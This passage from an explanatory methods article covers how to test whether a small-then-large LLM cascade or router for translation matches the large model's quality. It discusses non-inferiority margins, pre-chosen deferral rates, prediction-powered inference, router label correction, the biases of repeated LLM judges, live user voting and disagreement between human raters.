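The sample size also has to account for sentences from the same document, since their ratings may be correlated. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for such grouped data.

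### Choose the margin and the deferral rate first

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, set before anyone sees the data. Published comparisons often omit it. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to the original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance.

For a cascade, the margin also needs to be small compared with the large model's advantage. Random deferral loses a fraction 1 − η of that advantage. If the large model is 1.5 points better than the small one, random deferral at 50% loses 0.75 points and should fail a test with a margin of 0.5. But if the advantage is 0.8 points, random deferral loses 0.4 and would pass with enough ratings. A cascade should therefore also have to beat random deferral.

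Some researchers set the margin from measurement noise. Before looking at the effect being tested, *ETA* (2026) set its margin to the largest difference between runs that should have behaved identically. This prevents researchers from choosing a margin to suit the result, but it also gives a noisier experiment a wider margin, regardless of how large a loss users would notice.

The deferral rate should be chosen with the same discipline. A developer who tests ten rates and reports the lowest one that passes gives the cascade ten chances to pass by luck. If the tests were independent and the cascade were exactly at the margin at every rate, the chance of at least one false pass would be 40% instead of 5%. Tests at neighbouring rates share most of their ratings, so the actual chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

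The simplest solution is to pick one rate from the metric scores before seeing human ratings. Testing five rates, each at the 1% level, raises the number of kept inputs needed in the worked example from 619 to 1,004. An option that needs fewer inputs is to list the rates in advance from highest to lowest, test each at the 5% level, and stop at the first failure. This keeps the overall chance of a false pass at 5% without further correction, and it suits a cascade because the highest rates are the easiest to pass.

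*CoVeR* (2026) sets a good example on a related problem, deciding when a search system should call a verifier. It fixed a margin of 2 percentage points before the full run and corrected for six planned tests. All five usable tests passed, with adjusted p-values of 0.0002 or less. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) set a 3-point margin after seeing the data, and its results were much closer. After correction for testing several model sizes, the p-values for two of the sizes were 0.051.

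A preregistered test can also fail to support a router. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports one that compared an oracle with a router that chooses how to filter LLM judges' verdicts. The router was good at identifying which situation it was in, but its precision was up to 2.8 points lower than the oracle's, and the test did not establish non-inferiority.

### Use metric scores to stretch the ratings

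Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a small set of human ratings with a large set of metric scores. MINTADJUST corrects one metric with others and can keep any error they share, whereas PPI uses the human ratings to remove the metric's bias. Let H be the difference between two systems' human ratings on an input, and F the difference between their metric scores. The estimated difference in quality is

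λ × (average F on unrated inputs) + average of (H − λF) on rated inputs

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the metric, and at λ = 0 it uses human ratings alone. If the rated inputs are a random sample, the metric's bias appears with opposite signs in the two terms and cancels on average. Using the metric makes the estimate less noisy, so it needs fewer human ratings to reach the same precision. With the best λ and many more unrated inputs than rated ones, the share of ratings saved is the square of the correlation between H and F.

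Gao and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing 20 to 200 human-rated inputs and 800 unrated ones from the WMT datasets. The 95% confidence intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, an LLM judge, were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. PPI intervals that used the same judge contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

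These experiments compared ordinary translation systems, but a developer could apply the method to the inputs a cascade keeps. Even the routing metric could then supply F, because a random sample of kept inputs includes the right proportion of translations that the metric overrates. The developer would also need the large model's translations of those inputs, which a test set can provide but a live cascade normally doesn't.

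PPI may only modestly reduce the number of ratings needed. If H and F correlate at 0.5, it cuts the 619 rating pairs in the example to about 464. If the correlation is 0.27, the highest rank correlation that Kovacs and colleagues found between CometKiwi22 and their raters, about 574 pairs are still needed. The correlation may be especially low on kept inputs, because the cascade has already removed the lowest-scoring translations.

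PPI can also be unreliable with very small samples. In simulations with occasional extreme differences, the standard version of the test produced too many false positives, and a permutation test was more reliable. Gao and colleagues did not model disagreement between raters, so their intervals don't account for the possibility that another rater would have preferred the other system.

### Correct the labels before training a router

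A router trained on scores from a metric or judge learns the predictable errors in those scores. *Meta-Router* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove these errors from the training labels using a small set of more reliable "gold-standard" evaluations.

The method estimates, for each kind of query, how far the cheap preference labels differ from the gold-standard ones. It then adds that difference to the preference labels and trains the router on both sets. No query needs both kinds of label, because the method estimates the difference by comparing similar queries from the two sets, but both sets must contain such queries. If the gold-standard set contained only questions with clear answers and the preference set only open-ended ones, the method would have nothing to compare.

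Zhang and colleagues tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The router chose between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. It was trained with 100, 500 or 1,000 gold-standard labels, and they repeated each experiment 100 times with 500 test questions. Routers trained on corrected labels improved more on random routing than those trained on a simple mixture of both kinds of label, especially when gold-standard labels were scarce. The simple mixture improved little on random routing even when gold-standard labels were relatively plentiful. The paper shows these gains only as curves.

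Even the "gold" labels came from GPT-5-mini, which produced them by applying the physicians' criteria and produced the other labels by simply choosing the better answer. The experiment therefore shows that the method can move a router from one GPT-5-mini evaluation towards a more careful one. It can't remove errors common to both evaluations, and the test also used the more careful one. A translation version of the method could use human ratings as the gold standard to correct XCOMET-XXL gains, but the developer would need separate ratings to test the resulting router.

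### Ask the judge again

Evaluating with a second score from the same LLM judge removes only the judge's random error, which may be a small part of the total. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how much more repeated votes from the same judge agreed than they would if their errors were independent. The correlations were 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. If the errors in a cascade's scores were as strongly correlated, a second score would remove only about 3% to 6% of the inflation with Qwen3 and about a third with MiniMax.

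A judge can also be consistent and still biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that two widely used judges gave verdicts that were more than 95% reliable on repetition but severely biased towards answers in a particular position. Switching to a judge from another company, as Xue and colleagues did, is a stronger check than repeating the same one.

A second score is more useful for estimating an oracle's performance, if random error is a large part of the problem. The oracle can choose a model using one set of scores and take that model's result from another. Chen mentions separating selection from evaluation but does not apply it. With the 11 models and 30 recorded answers per question in Chen's study, the estimated ceiling for a router could in theory be too high by as much as 20 percentage points, but this worst-case bound is too loose to use as a correction.

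### Let users vote

Live preference tests avoid automatic metrics. *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) describes a public website where a user enters a question and a budget, and several routers each recommend a model. The two models with the most recommendations answer the question. The user sees the answers without the models' names and picks a winner, calls a tie or rejects both. Every router that recommended the winning model gets credit.

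Lai and colleagues ranked 19 routers using the 109 votes the site had recorded by June 8, 2026, and they describe the ranking as an early snapshot. Win rates ranged from 18%, for Hybrid LLM, to 80%. Even if a router were involved in all 109 votes, its win rate would be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, and a router takes part only when its chosen model is one of the two finalists.

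That rule also means that a router's unusual but excellent choice will rarely reach the final pair, so the router gets no credit for it. And because the finalists are the two most recommended models, the results don't show how much quality a router loses compared with always using the strongest model.

A developer could measure that for a cascade by running the large model on a random share of the inputs the small model kept and showing users both answers in random order. This would work better for chatbots than for translation, since people who need a translation often can't read the source and so couldn't tell that the fluent sentence about an out-of-stock parcel was wrong.

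### Plan for raters who disagree

Human ratings have their own errors, and adding inputs reduces only some of them. Suppose translators differ in how much they favour one model's style, so that the average difference they would report varies between translators with a standard deviation of 1 point. If one translator rates all 619 inputs in the worked example and the test allows for this variation, an equally good cascade's chance of passing falls from 80% to about 24%. Dividing the inputs among six translators raises it to about 54% without adding ratings. Having all six rate the same few dozen inputs would show how much they disagree.

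Having raters mark errors instead of giving a single score may make the ratings more consistent, but it takes longer. Even simple judgements can be hard to settle. Chen had people check whether models' final answers matched a supplied key, with two judgements for each response. The two judgements were definite and in agreement for only 11 of 30 responses to graduate-level science questions. Chen kept the other 19 in the sample as undetermined. Dropping them would have left only the easy cases and made the ratings look more reliable than they were.
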